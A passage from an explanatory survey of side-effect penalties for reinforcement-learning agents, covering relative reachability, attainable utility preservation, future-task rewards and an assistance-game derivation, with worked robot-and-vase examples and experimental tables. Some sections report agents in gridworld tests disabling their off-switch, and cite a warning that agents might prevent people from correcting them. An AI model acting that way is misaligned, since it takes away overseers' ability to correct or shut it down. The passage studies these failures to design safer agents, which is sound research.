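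The recursion allows for uncertainty about the reward, because b can range over reward functions as well as transition functions. But this uncertainty can protect the vase only if at least one reward function in the prior includes it. If the robot is unsure whether its owner prefers speed or saving battery power, and both candidate rewards ignore the vase, it behaves just as before. How the robot learns the true reward also matters. In the usual methods, the agent observes the rewards it receives. A robot that learns this way, and whose owner has never entered a deduction for breakages, would break a vase, see no deduction and conclude that vases don't matter.

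To value waiting, the agent must also expect to get evidence and to be able to use it. Suppose there is an even chance that the council will withdraw the building permit before the survey comes back. Waiting is then worth only 2.5, so at B = 2 the robot should clear today, which is worth 3. Suppose instead that the robot's contract and reward end tonight, but its owner could hire someone else after the survey. The robot counts only today's payment and clears for any positive B, although its owner would do better to wait whenever B is below 4. Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish the length of one episode from the period over which the agent adds up reward, and note that the right amount of exploration depends heavily on how much time is left. If the agent adds up reward over too short a period, it ignores options that its owner still has.

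Finally, the agent must actually be able to solve the recursion, and for most problems this is impossible.

### How real planners approximate the recursion

Each further step an agent looks ahead can multiply the number of hyper-states it has to consider by the number of physical states. With ten physical states and twelve steps, that is about a trillion hyper-states. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe the general problem as intractable. Their approximation draws on bandit problems, which have efficient exact solutions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs.

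The shortcut that takes the least computation is certainty-equivalent planning. The agent averages over its belief to get a single model, then plans in that model as though it will never learn anything more. This is the same as the economists' naive planner, and at B = 2 it clears the wood. The agent does update its belief when evidence arrives, and in many problems it can then correct its course, but here the report arrives after the wood is gone.

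Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws one complete model at random from the agent's belief, follows the best policy for that model and draws again later. Half the time, the robot draws the model with sound ground. In that model, clearing today gives a reward of 12 and clearing tomorrow gives 10, so the robot clears today. The other half of the time, it draws unsound ground and leaves the wood alone until the survey arrives. Its average result is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. The robot sometimes waits, but never in order to learn, because each model it draws already specifies whether the ground is sound.

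Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that posterior sampling can converge on the best policy, but may do so very slowly. That is useful to an agent that gets many attempts, but a robot that clears its only plot can't try again. Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with a goal hidden in one of several cells. The agent had six episodes of 15 steps and returned to the start after each one. Posterior sampling walked straight to one guessed cell after another, often crossing cells it had already checked. It needed all six episodes to match an agent that knew where the goal was, while a Bayes-optimal search needed two.

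Guez and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), also draws one model at a time, but uses each for only one imagined run. It stores the results in a tree whose branches are possible histories of actions and observations. About half of the robot's imagined runs have sound ground. Runs that begin with clearing return 12 or −6 and average 3. Runs that begin with waiting split at the survey report. The algorithm finds that clearing returns 10 on the "good" branch and −8 on the "bad" branch, where it gradually stops trying to clear. The estimate for waiting approaches 5, so the robot waits.

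Unlike in posterior sampling, the choices in the tree depend only on what the robot would have observed by then, not on which model the algorithm drew. Guez and colleagues prove that with unlimited runs the method converges on the Bayes-optimal values, but with few runs its estimates can still be wrong. When an imagined run reaches a part of the tree the algorithm has not yet explored, a simple default policy finishes the run. If that policy chose at random between clearing and leaving the wood, waiting would at first appear to be worth about 0.5, and a robot that stopped computing then would clear the plot.

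VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, moves the computation to an earlier training phase. The designers train the agent on many tasks drawn from some distribution. One neural network turns the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that represents the current task. A second network chooses actions based on the physical state and that distribution. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the networks' parameters stay fixed within a task, and the agent adapts only through changes in the inferred distribution. From the third episode onwards in the grid experiment, VariBAD matched the agent that knew the goal.

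A robot trained in this way on thousands of simulated plots, half of them sound, would earn an average of 5 per plot by waiting for the survey and 3 by clearing at once. If training succeeded, it would wait at B = 2 without planning on the day. But the distribution of training tasks now serves as its prior. If 95% of the simulated plots had been sound, clearing at once would have earned an average of 11.1 and waiting 9.5, so the robot would have learned to clear.

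### A penalty in place of planning

Suppose a designer puts a tax on clearing today equal to 4, the quasi-option value from the economists' calculation. The table gives the average reward each type of planner would earn, before subtracting the tax. The last row assumes that BAMCP has had enough runs, or VariBAD enough representative training, to behave optimally.

| Planner | B = 2, no tax | B = 2, tax of 4 | B = 6, no tax | B = 6, tax of 4 |
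|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Posterior sampling | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Bayes-adaptive | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The tax makes the certainty-equivalent robot choose correctly in both cases, because it adds exactly the value that planner leaves out. The same tax leaves the Bayes-adaptive robot 2 worse off when B is 6. For posterior sampling, no single tax is right in both cases. The tax must exceed 2 to stop the robot from clearing at B = 2. But at B = 6, when clearing is best, a robot that has sampled the unsound model does not clear even without a tax.

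Planners between these extremes need the penalty only in some problems. The survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describes forward search, in which the agent follows the recursion for a fixed number of steps and then fills in a default value. Suppose the ground survey takes five steps to arrive and the robot looks three steps ahead. Its search ends with the wood standing and its belief unchanged, and a default based on today's odds gives that position a value of 1. Adding 4 to the default for a standing wood restores the correct value of 5, and a penalty of 4 for clearing leads to the same choice. If the robot looks five steps ahead, its search already includes the report, so adding 4 would be an error. A penalty can therefore substitute for planning beyond the point where the search ends.

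The number is hard to find because the 4 came from solving the whole problem with learning included, which is the computation a shallow planner is meant to avoid. A designer might solve a few representative cases in advance and reuse the result, or just guess.

Reinforcement learning has a well-studied example of a simple term that replaces planning over beliefs. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus, plans in the average model with its belief frozen, as a certainty-equivalent planner does, but adds a bonus to the reward for each action in each state:

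bonus = β / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, including the counts in its prior. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a planning horizon of H steps, Kolter and Ng set β to 2H². They prove that the bonus is then large enough to cover anything the agent could have gained by planning with its future beliefs. They also prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the algorithm fails to come close to the Bayes-optimal value grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

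Like Arrow and Fisher's correction, this adds a term to a planner that ignores learning, to make up for the omission. But the term has the opposite effect on the robot. It rewards actions the agent has rarely tried, so a robot that has never cleared a plot gets a bonus for clearing, which it already overvalues relative to waiting. The guarantee would not prevent this, because it limits the number of bad steps but not how bad each one is, and it compares the agent with the best policy available from its current state. Once the wood is gone, the robot has no better option, so all its later steps count as near-optimal.

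An older heuristic, which the survey attributes to Dearden and colleagues (1999), has a related flaw. It adds to each action's expected value the value of learning exactly what that action is worth. At B = 2 this gives clearing and waiting the same score, 6.5, and for any larger B the robot clears. More than half of the score for clearing comes from what the robot would learn about the ground by clearing it, but by then it could no longer use the information. To be useful here, a bonus for learning would have to depend on whether the agent can still change course afterwards, which is roughly what penalties for lost options measure.

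Unlike a fixed penalty, Kolter and Ng's bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. A penalty that stands in for planning should shrink too. Once the survey has confirmed that the ground is sound, the robot has nothing more to learn, so the correct penalty is zero. A penalty that stayed at 12 would stop the robot from ever clearing, even when clearing was certain to gain 10.

Experiments suggest that a simple term works well only in simple problems. Guez and colleagues compared their planner with the exploration bonus on standard test tasks, tuning both and limiting computing time per step. On a small task with two loops of states, the planner scored 387.6 and the bonus 386. The scores were 32.7 and 10 on a ten-by-ten grid, and 965 and 185 in a maze. They note that early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact form of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.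 They did not directly test penalties for irreversible actions, but a designer choosing λ would face the same difficulty.

### Agents built on language models

Most agents that companies now deploy on real computers don't use any of these planners. Instead, a large language model chooses each step from a written record of the task, within a workflow that engineers have set up. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) describe prompting and such workflows as the current default in *Position*. They consider it infeasible, in realistic systems, to make the language model itself maintain and update full Bayesian beliefs.

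Part of their evidence comes from tests of how language models revise their predictions as they read more data. A Bayesian's expected posterior must equal its prior. The robot's belief of 0.5, for example, is the average of the 1 and the 0 it may hold after the survey. Papamarkou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Falck and colleagues, which found that pretrained models often violate conditions of this kind. An agent that violates them has no sound basis for calculating the value of waiting. The other difficulty is that a language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text. A model can be almost certain how a command to delete a folder should continue without having a settled estimate of whether the user wants the folder deleted.

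Such agents may still behave cautiously because their developers trained or instructed them to ask first or make backups. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that simple prompting works well on short tasks where people can easily correct mistakes, and that there is little evidence so far that lacking explicit probabilities holds these systems back. They expect explicit beliefs to become more necessary as tasks get longer and the stakes rise.

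They propose leaving the language model as it is and placing a small Bayesian controller above it. The controller would hold beliefs about a few quantities, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and would call another tool only when the expected improvement outweighed the resources used. They offer this as a starting point, not a complete working system. Such a controller could count the value of waiting for evidence, but only evidence about the quantities its designers had included.

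## What do the penalties measure, and can they be derived from uncertainty about goals?

A Bayes-adaptive agent protects an option only if using it might later earn reward. Researchers designed option-preservation penalties to make an agent keep options even when nobody had specified what they were for, so they needed to measure options directly. They chose relative reachability in 2018 and attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2019, largely by intuition. Researchers only later tried to derive such penalties from an agent's uncertainty about its goals.

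### Counting the states that remain reachable

A room of four squares is enough to work out both measures. The robot starts in the top-left square, a vase is in the top-right, and the two lower squares are empty. The robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, and it breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. The room has seven states, three with the vase intact and the robot in one of the other squares, and four with the vase broken and the robot in any square.

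Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γ_r^N ]

Here N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ_r is a discount factor for distance. With γ_r = 0.9, the robot's current state has reachability 1, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state it can never reach has 0. With γ_r = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the best available chance of ever reaching y.

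Relative reachability compares the current state, s_t, with the baseline state, s_t′:

d(s_t; s_t′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over all states s of max( R(s_t′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out any state that has become easier to reach, so d is the average loss of reachability.

If the robot steps onto the vase, it can no longer reach the three states with an intact vase. It could have reached all seven states if it had stayed put. With γ_r = 1, d is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43. For stepping down, d is zero because the robot can step back up. With γ_r = 0.9, d for breaking the vase is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/7, or about 0.39, because the lost states were zero, one and two steps away. For stepping down, d is now about 0.06, because the robot ends up one step further from five of the seven states.

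An older and simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking others. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states. Breaking one vase makes half the states unreachable, and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable, so relative reachability still penalizes the agent for breaking the second.

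They tested this in the gridworld with the box that can get stuck in a corner. The agent can avoid trapping the box by taking a slightly longer route and pushing it to the right. Even this route is irreversible in the strict sense, because after pushing the box back the agent ends up on the other side of it. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the box in the corner, agents with the simple measure scored 0 whatever the baseline, while agents with relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1.

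### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. These are goals the agent doesn't pursue, though it keeps track of how well it could. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the AUP reward is:

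PENALTY(s, a) = Σ over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σ over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the penalty's weight. Dividing by SCALE expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could achieve if it did nothing first, so doubling all the auxiliary rewards doesn't change the penalty.

In the four-square room, one auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, and another gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in the bottom-right square. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 10.

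| Robot's move | Q for the vase | Q for the corner | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step down | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Step onto the vase | 0 | 9 | 10.9 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, breaking the vase costs the robot 0.40 in reward and stepping down costs 0.03.

The example includes a goal about the vase, which a designer who had forgotten about vases wouldn't have supplied. Turner and colleagues instead drew their auxiliary functions at random, giving every state a number between 0 and 1. Random functions can still penalize breaking the vase, as the room shows. Under a random reward function, a patient robot does best by going to the highest-valued state it can reach and staying there. The highest of seven random numbers averages 7/8, and the highest of four averages 4/5, so breaking the vase lowers the average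 value of a random goal by about 9%.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that easily reversible actions receive only a small penalty. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9 and k = 1, this limit is 1, out of a possible 10.

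Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP that has one auxiliary reward function per state, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and that counts only losses. Relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, which is impractical in a large environment, whereas AUP requires only one Q-function per auxiliary reward function.

### Choosing the baseline

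Both measures depend on a baseline, and a poor choice can make the agent cause harm it would otherwise have no reason to cause. A starting-state baseline is known to penalize the agent for other people's changes as well as its own. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it. Agents using relative reachability or AUP with that baseline took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating it is irreversible.

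With an inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent isn't penalized for allowing it. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Agents using relative reachability with distance discounted collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

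AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the new baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has no rescue to offset. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a belt, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing more after that action.

Even this can miss avoidable harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running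 the inaction baseline from the start of the task and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. In the belt example, the agent would not put the vase back if it were rewarded for every state with an intact vase instead of for the act of rescue.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

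### Why AUP also penalizes gains

In the table above, the robot gets a penalty of 0.9 for stepping down because the step brings the corner closer. Turner and colleagues penalize gains like this, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better able to do what its designers want, because the agent could also gain by disabling its off-switch. Suppose the designers are about to shut the agent down to correct its reward. An agent that is off can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for nearly all of them. A penalty on every change would be large in this case, whereas a penalty on losses alone would ignore the increase.

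The experiments compared several versions in five gridworlds, scoring 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect. The agents had perfect models of their worlds, planned nine steps ahead and used 30 random auxiliary functions. A separate learner without a model had estimated the Q-values of these functions over 6,000 practice episodes, and it was tested too. A tick means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

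| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, learned without a model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
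| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

The results in the table reflect the baseline and the treatment of gains more than the difference between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences. Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch test with an inaction baseline and found that, under both measures, agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losses but not when they were penalized for all changes. They added that penalizing gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

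The agent without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared actions over a single step. Staying on forever is worth 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. But an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch a moment later, so the one-step comparison gives a difference of only 1.

In the box world, five random auxiliary functions were enough for good behaviour. These functions give no reward after an episode ends, so finishing the task incurs a penalty equal to SCALE and leaves a net reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. At any λ above 1, the agent never finished.

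### A reward for future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a penalty from a simple assumption, that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. The present task ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, and an unknown task follows. Future task i has probability F(i) and pays 1 for reaching a goal state g_i. If N_i(s) is the number of steps from s to that goal under the best policy, the task is worth V_i(s) = E[γ^N_i(s)] to an agent starting in s. The agent therefore receives an extra reward in each state:

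r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ over i of F(i) · V_i(s)

β is the importance of future tasks relative to the present one. D(s) is 1 if the present task has ended in s and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues set F(i) to 1/|S|, a uniform prior over every possible goal state.

In the four-square room with γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.85 if the robot stays put and 0.52 if it steps onto the vase. The difference, 0.34 when calculated from the unrounded sums, is an expected loss on the next job. Calculating this loss requires someone to choose a prior, but not to define side effects for the robot.

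Rewarding reversibility, as earlier work on safe exploration did, is the special case with one future task. If F(1) = 1 and g₁ is the starting state, the extra reward depends only on how quickly the agent could return to that state. An agent that has to make an omelette loses this reward when it breaks the first egg, and it loses nothing more if it then sets the kitchen on fire. With many possible future tasks, the agent still has a reason to keep the ones that don't need the egg achievable.

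### Taking someone's food to keep options open

A uniform prior over goals includes goals that involve the food on someone's plate. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't achieve those goals, so it can earn more future-task reward by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. Under their formal definition, an agent has this incentive if some policy collects more reward than the baseline policy of doing nothing when the reward for the present task is removed and only r_aux remains.

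They show how easily it arises with two states. In x₀ the food is on the plate, and in x₁ it is gone. If the agent does nothing, x₀ turns into x₁ for good, but another action keeps the world in x₀. Interfering pays whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.9, the agent leaves the food alone only if the task with the empty plate is at least ten times as likely as the task with the full one. Under a uniform prior it always interferes.

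Better planning would not remove this incentive, because the agent is correctly maximizing a reward that treats the food only as material for its own later tasks. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to preserve care for others, similarly argues that the futures that the future-task method and AUP protect are the agent's own options.

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to filter the future tasks through a baseline. They imagine a reference agent that did nothing during the present task and then pursues the same future task from its own state, s′. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal, so the value of task i becomes

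V_i(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)) ]

In the reference agent's world, the person has eaten the food. Tasks that need the food therefore give no reward whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to take it.

In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, this recovers the incentives of relative reachability. Let n and n′ be the real agent's and the reference agent's distances to a goal. The value of the task is then the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′, and

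max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n) = γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The left-hand side is the relative reachability penalty for that goal. The agent can't influence γ^n′, because the baseline runs from the start of the task whatever the agent does, so maximizing the filtered reward is the same as minimizing the penalty. In the room, the filtered sum is 0.85 for staying put and 0.46 for breaking the vase, which gives the same 0.39 difference as the earlier calculation. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in any deterministic environment no policy collects more of this reward than the baseline policy, which removes the interference incentive.

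The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose someone walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. If the agent does nothing, its own vase and the reference agent's vase both survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the method samples chance events separately in the two worlds. If the agent keeps the visitor away from the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere. To prevent this, both worlds would need the same chance events, so that the visitor knocks over the vase in both or in neither. Krakovna and colleagues say it's unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

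The averaging over states in relative reachability can therefore be derived from a uniform prior over goals. The filter doesn't follow from any prior, because it rests on a separate judgement that the agent isn't responsible for losses that would have happened anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds with agents that learned by trial and error. In the coin worlds, boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins, and the side effect is pushing a box against a wall. Collecting a coin is also irreversible. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training. In the last two rows, a neural network estimates the value of future tasks.

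| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Network estimate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Network estimate with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

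The exact method behaves as the theory predicts, but it became too large to compute with three boxes and three coins. The network can handle that size, where it causes about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

### An objective that becomes known later

The future-task method treats the present reward as correct and the next task as unknown. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) applies reward uncertainty to the present task as well. It uses an assistance game, in which a human knows the true reward function and an assistant tries to maximize it without knowing it. The assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the reward function, which the human reveals later.

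The wooded plot becomes a problem of this kind if the robot knows that the ground is sound but not what its owner wants. The owner is equally likely to want a building site, which makes a cleared plot worth 10, or to want the wood, which makes a cleared plot worth −8. The owner will tell the robot tomorrow. As with the survey, the average value is 5 if the wood is still standing and 1 if it is gone. Clearing today therefore lowers the robot's ability to serve its owner by 4 and is worthwhile only if B exceeds 4. A robot whose written reward contained only B would choose correctly if its designers subtracted 4 for clearing.

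Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove the general version. Let R̄(s) be the average reward in state s over all the objectives the assistant considers possible. Let V̄(s) be the average, over the same objectives, of the most it could earn from s onwards if it knew which one was true. If the human reveals the objective at time t, the assistant's expected total is

E[ Σ from i = 0 to t − 1 of γ^i · R̄(s_i) + γ^t · V̄(s_t) ]

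The sum is the proxy reward that the assistant collects before it learns the true objective. The last term is its ability to pursue the range of possible objectives from the state it is in when it learns the true one. The best policy before that point maximizes this total.

The result depends on these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions. The assistant observes the state fully, and the problem it solves includes the correct transition function.
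- The reward depends only on the current state, and the prior covers only reward functions within fixed bounds.
- The human's message has no effect on the state of the world.
- The human reveals the entire true reward function at once. The timing is random and independent of everything that has happened, and the assistant learns nothing about the objective before then.
- Once it knows the objective, the assistant pursues it optimally.

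### Where the penalty's weight comes from

To get a penalty with a fixed weight, Turner and colleagues add one more condition, that the human has the same probability p of revealing the objective at every step. In each state, the human then either speaks, and the rest is worth V̄(s), or stays silent, and the assistant collects R̄(s) and continues. The assistant can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

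R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

Dividing by 1 − p and subtracting the ability the assistant would have had under some baseline policy gives a formula that resembles AUP:

R̄(s) − [p / (1 − p)] · [ V̄(baseline state) − V̄(s) ]

The weight λ is thus p/(1 − p). If the designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If they expect to correct it after two, the weight is 1. The weight on options is larger when the correction is due sooner, because the agent will soon need them. In the 2019 paper, λ loosely stood for how wrong the reward might be, whereas in the 2022 derivation that doubt goes into the prior and λ depends only on when the correction is expected.

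A constant p is the least committal assumption for designers who know only the average delay. It also makes the best action depend on the state and not on the time elapsed, which makes the calculation much simpler. Partially observable problems are in general extremely hard to solve, unlike ordinary Markov decision processes. The future-task reward of 2020 is approximately the special case in which each possible objective is to reach one particular state and all objectives are equally likely.

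The formula still differs from AUP in two important ways. Its baseline term doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so the choice of baseline policy doesn't change the assistant's behaviour and can't remove the interference incentive. The formula also rewards gains in ability, which AUP penalizes, so the theorem supports acquiring options as much as keeping them open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and that choosing the baseline and the treatment of gains "remains more of an art than a science".

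### When the conditions fail

That is dangerous if the agent can affect whether the correction arrives. In the game, the human speaks at a set time whatever the assistant does, so the assistant has nothing to gain by preventing it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its environment with people might stop them from correcting it to keep pursuing its current objective, or might wander too far away to be reached.

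The options are worth less if the revelation may never come. Suppose the owner of the plot will reply tomorrow only with probability q, and otherwise the robot has to act on the average reward. Waiting is worth 5q + (1 − q), and the right deduction for clearing falls from 4 to 4q. If there is no chance of a reply, the robot can do no better than maximize the average reward.

If the human will tell the assistant its objective at a known time, no constant weight is correct. An assistant that will learn its objective at step ten can block a doorway at step three without losing anything, if it clears the doorway by then. If evidence about the objective arrives gradually, or if the assistant can ask for it, the problem no longer reduces to a fixed reward on states. The assistant then has to plan for how its beliefs will change, as a Bayes-adaptive agent does.

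The prior also has to be reasonable. If the owner actually wants the wood with probability 0.95, the right deduction is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so a robot that deducts 4 would wrongly clear the plot at B = 5. The theorem also requires the proxy reward to equal the average of the possible true rewards, whereas AUP uses whatever reward the designer wrote down.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP by the standard of this game. They ran agents with and without the penalty in the box world and in a grid where a person paces back and forth, then corrected the agents at step ten. An agent's score was the true reward it earned before the correction plus the most it could still earn afterwards. They drew 1,000 random reward functions as possible true objectives. In the box world, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 of them, and its average advantage across all 1,000 was 15.59. In the world with the person, it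 scored higher on only 493, and the median difference was slightly below zero. They could not explain why the two worlds differed.

They also scored the agents on the objective the designers intended, which rewards the goal and deducts 2 for the side effect. AUP's advantage was 472 in the box world and 495 in the other. On the exact opposite of that objective, AUP did worse by only 2 and 20. It therefore gave up little on either objective, but its large advantages came from the cases Turner's team had designed it for.

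### SafeLife and later tests

These grids have at most a few dozen states and one accident to avoid. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley created SafeLife as a harder test, with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells that don't affect its reward. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them in environments this large.

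Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did so for AUP the following year, using a single auxiliary reward function. An agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network learned over a million steps how much of this reward the agent could obtain. The AUP agent then trained for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

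| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher than PPO's |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

An agent with a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but it also earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, it usually wandered and earned no reward. This fits the gridworld results on starting-state baselines.

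Other results are harder to explain. Replacing the trained compression with a random projection of the image reduced side effects by 48% in the task with random new cells but only slightly in the others. In the 2019 gridworlds, adding auxiliary functions had reduced side effects, but here four or eight worked worse than one. The team suspected that an action that destroys a pattern lowers the value of most goals at once, so one goal is enough, but did not establish this. Behaviour also depended on λ, and at high values the agent stopped moving. The team tested the agents mainly in their training worlds, usually eight per run, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more worlds.

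These experiments, which date from 2018 to 2022, show that the penalties can protect things a reward leaves out. They used tables or small networks, and none of the agents planned over its own future beliefs, so the experiments do not test whether a Bayes-adaptive agent would benefit from them.

Researchers still use the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty that averages the losses across several value functions, with a stepwise inaction baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula to agents that write code or play text-based games, and reports fewer violations in both settings. But its penalty compares scores from a group of overseers, and those scores need not measure what the agent could still achieve. The results are therefore more direct evidence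 for penalizing departures from a cautious default action than for measuring lost options.

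## When does adding a penalty count the same loss twice?

A tax of 4 on clearing today corrects a naive planner, which overlooks the survey. Suppose a designer puts the same tax on a Bayes-adaptive robot, which already values waiting at 5 because it expects the survey. Clearing is worth B + 1, so the robot should clear whenever B is above 4. With the tax, it values clearing at B − 3 and clears only when B is above 8.

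When B is between 4 and 8, the robot waits when it should clear, and its owner loses B − 4 on average. At B = 5, for example, clearing is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5. The tax lowers the robot's value for clearing to 2, so the robot waits and the owner loses 1 on average. The loss grows to almost 4 as B approaches 8. Above 8 it disappears, because the robot clears despite the tax.

If B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the tax changes the robot's choice in 40% of cases, and the owner loses an average of 0.8 per plot. An untaxed naive planner makes the opposite mistake. It clears for any positive B and loses 4 − B whenever B is below 4, which also averages 0.8 per plot. Over this range, taxing a robot that doesn't need it causes the same average loss as failing to tax one that does. These averages already include the advantage that the wood is still there after a robot wrongly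 waits. The average loss grows with the square of the tax, so with a tax of 2 the owner would lose only 0.2 per plot.

### Why tests can miss it

At B = 2, the tax lowers the value of clearing from 3 to −1, and the robot waits, as it would without the tax. A designer who tested only this case might credit the tax for the robot's caution. At B = 9, the robot clears with or without the tax. The tax changes the robot's choice only when B is between 4 and 8, so only a test in that range reveals the problem.

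Lowering λ until the agent does something useful may not fix the problem. A designer who did this at B = 9 would stop as soon as the tax fell below 5, and the robot would then wrongly wait for every B between 4 and nearly 9.

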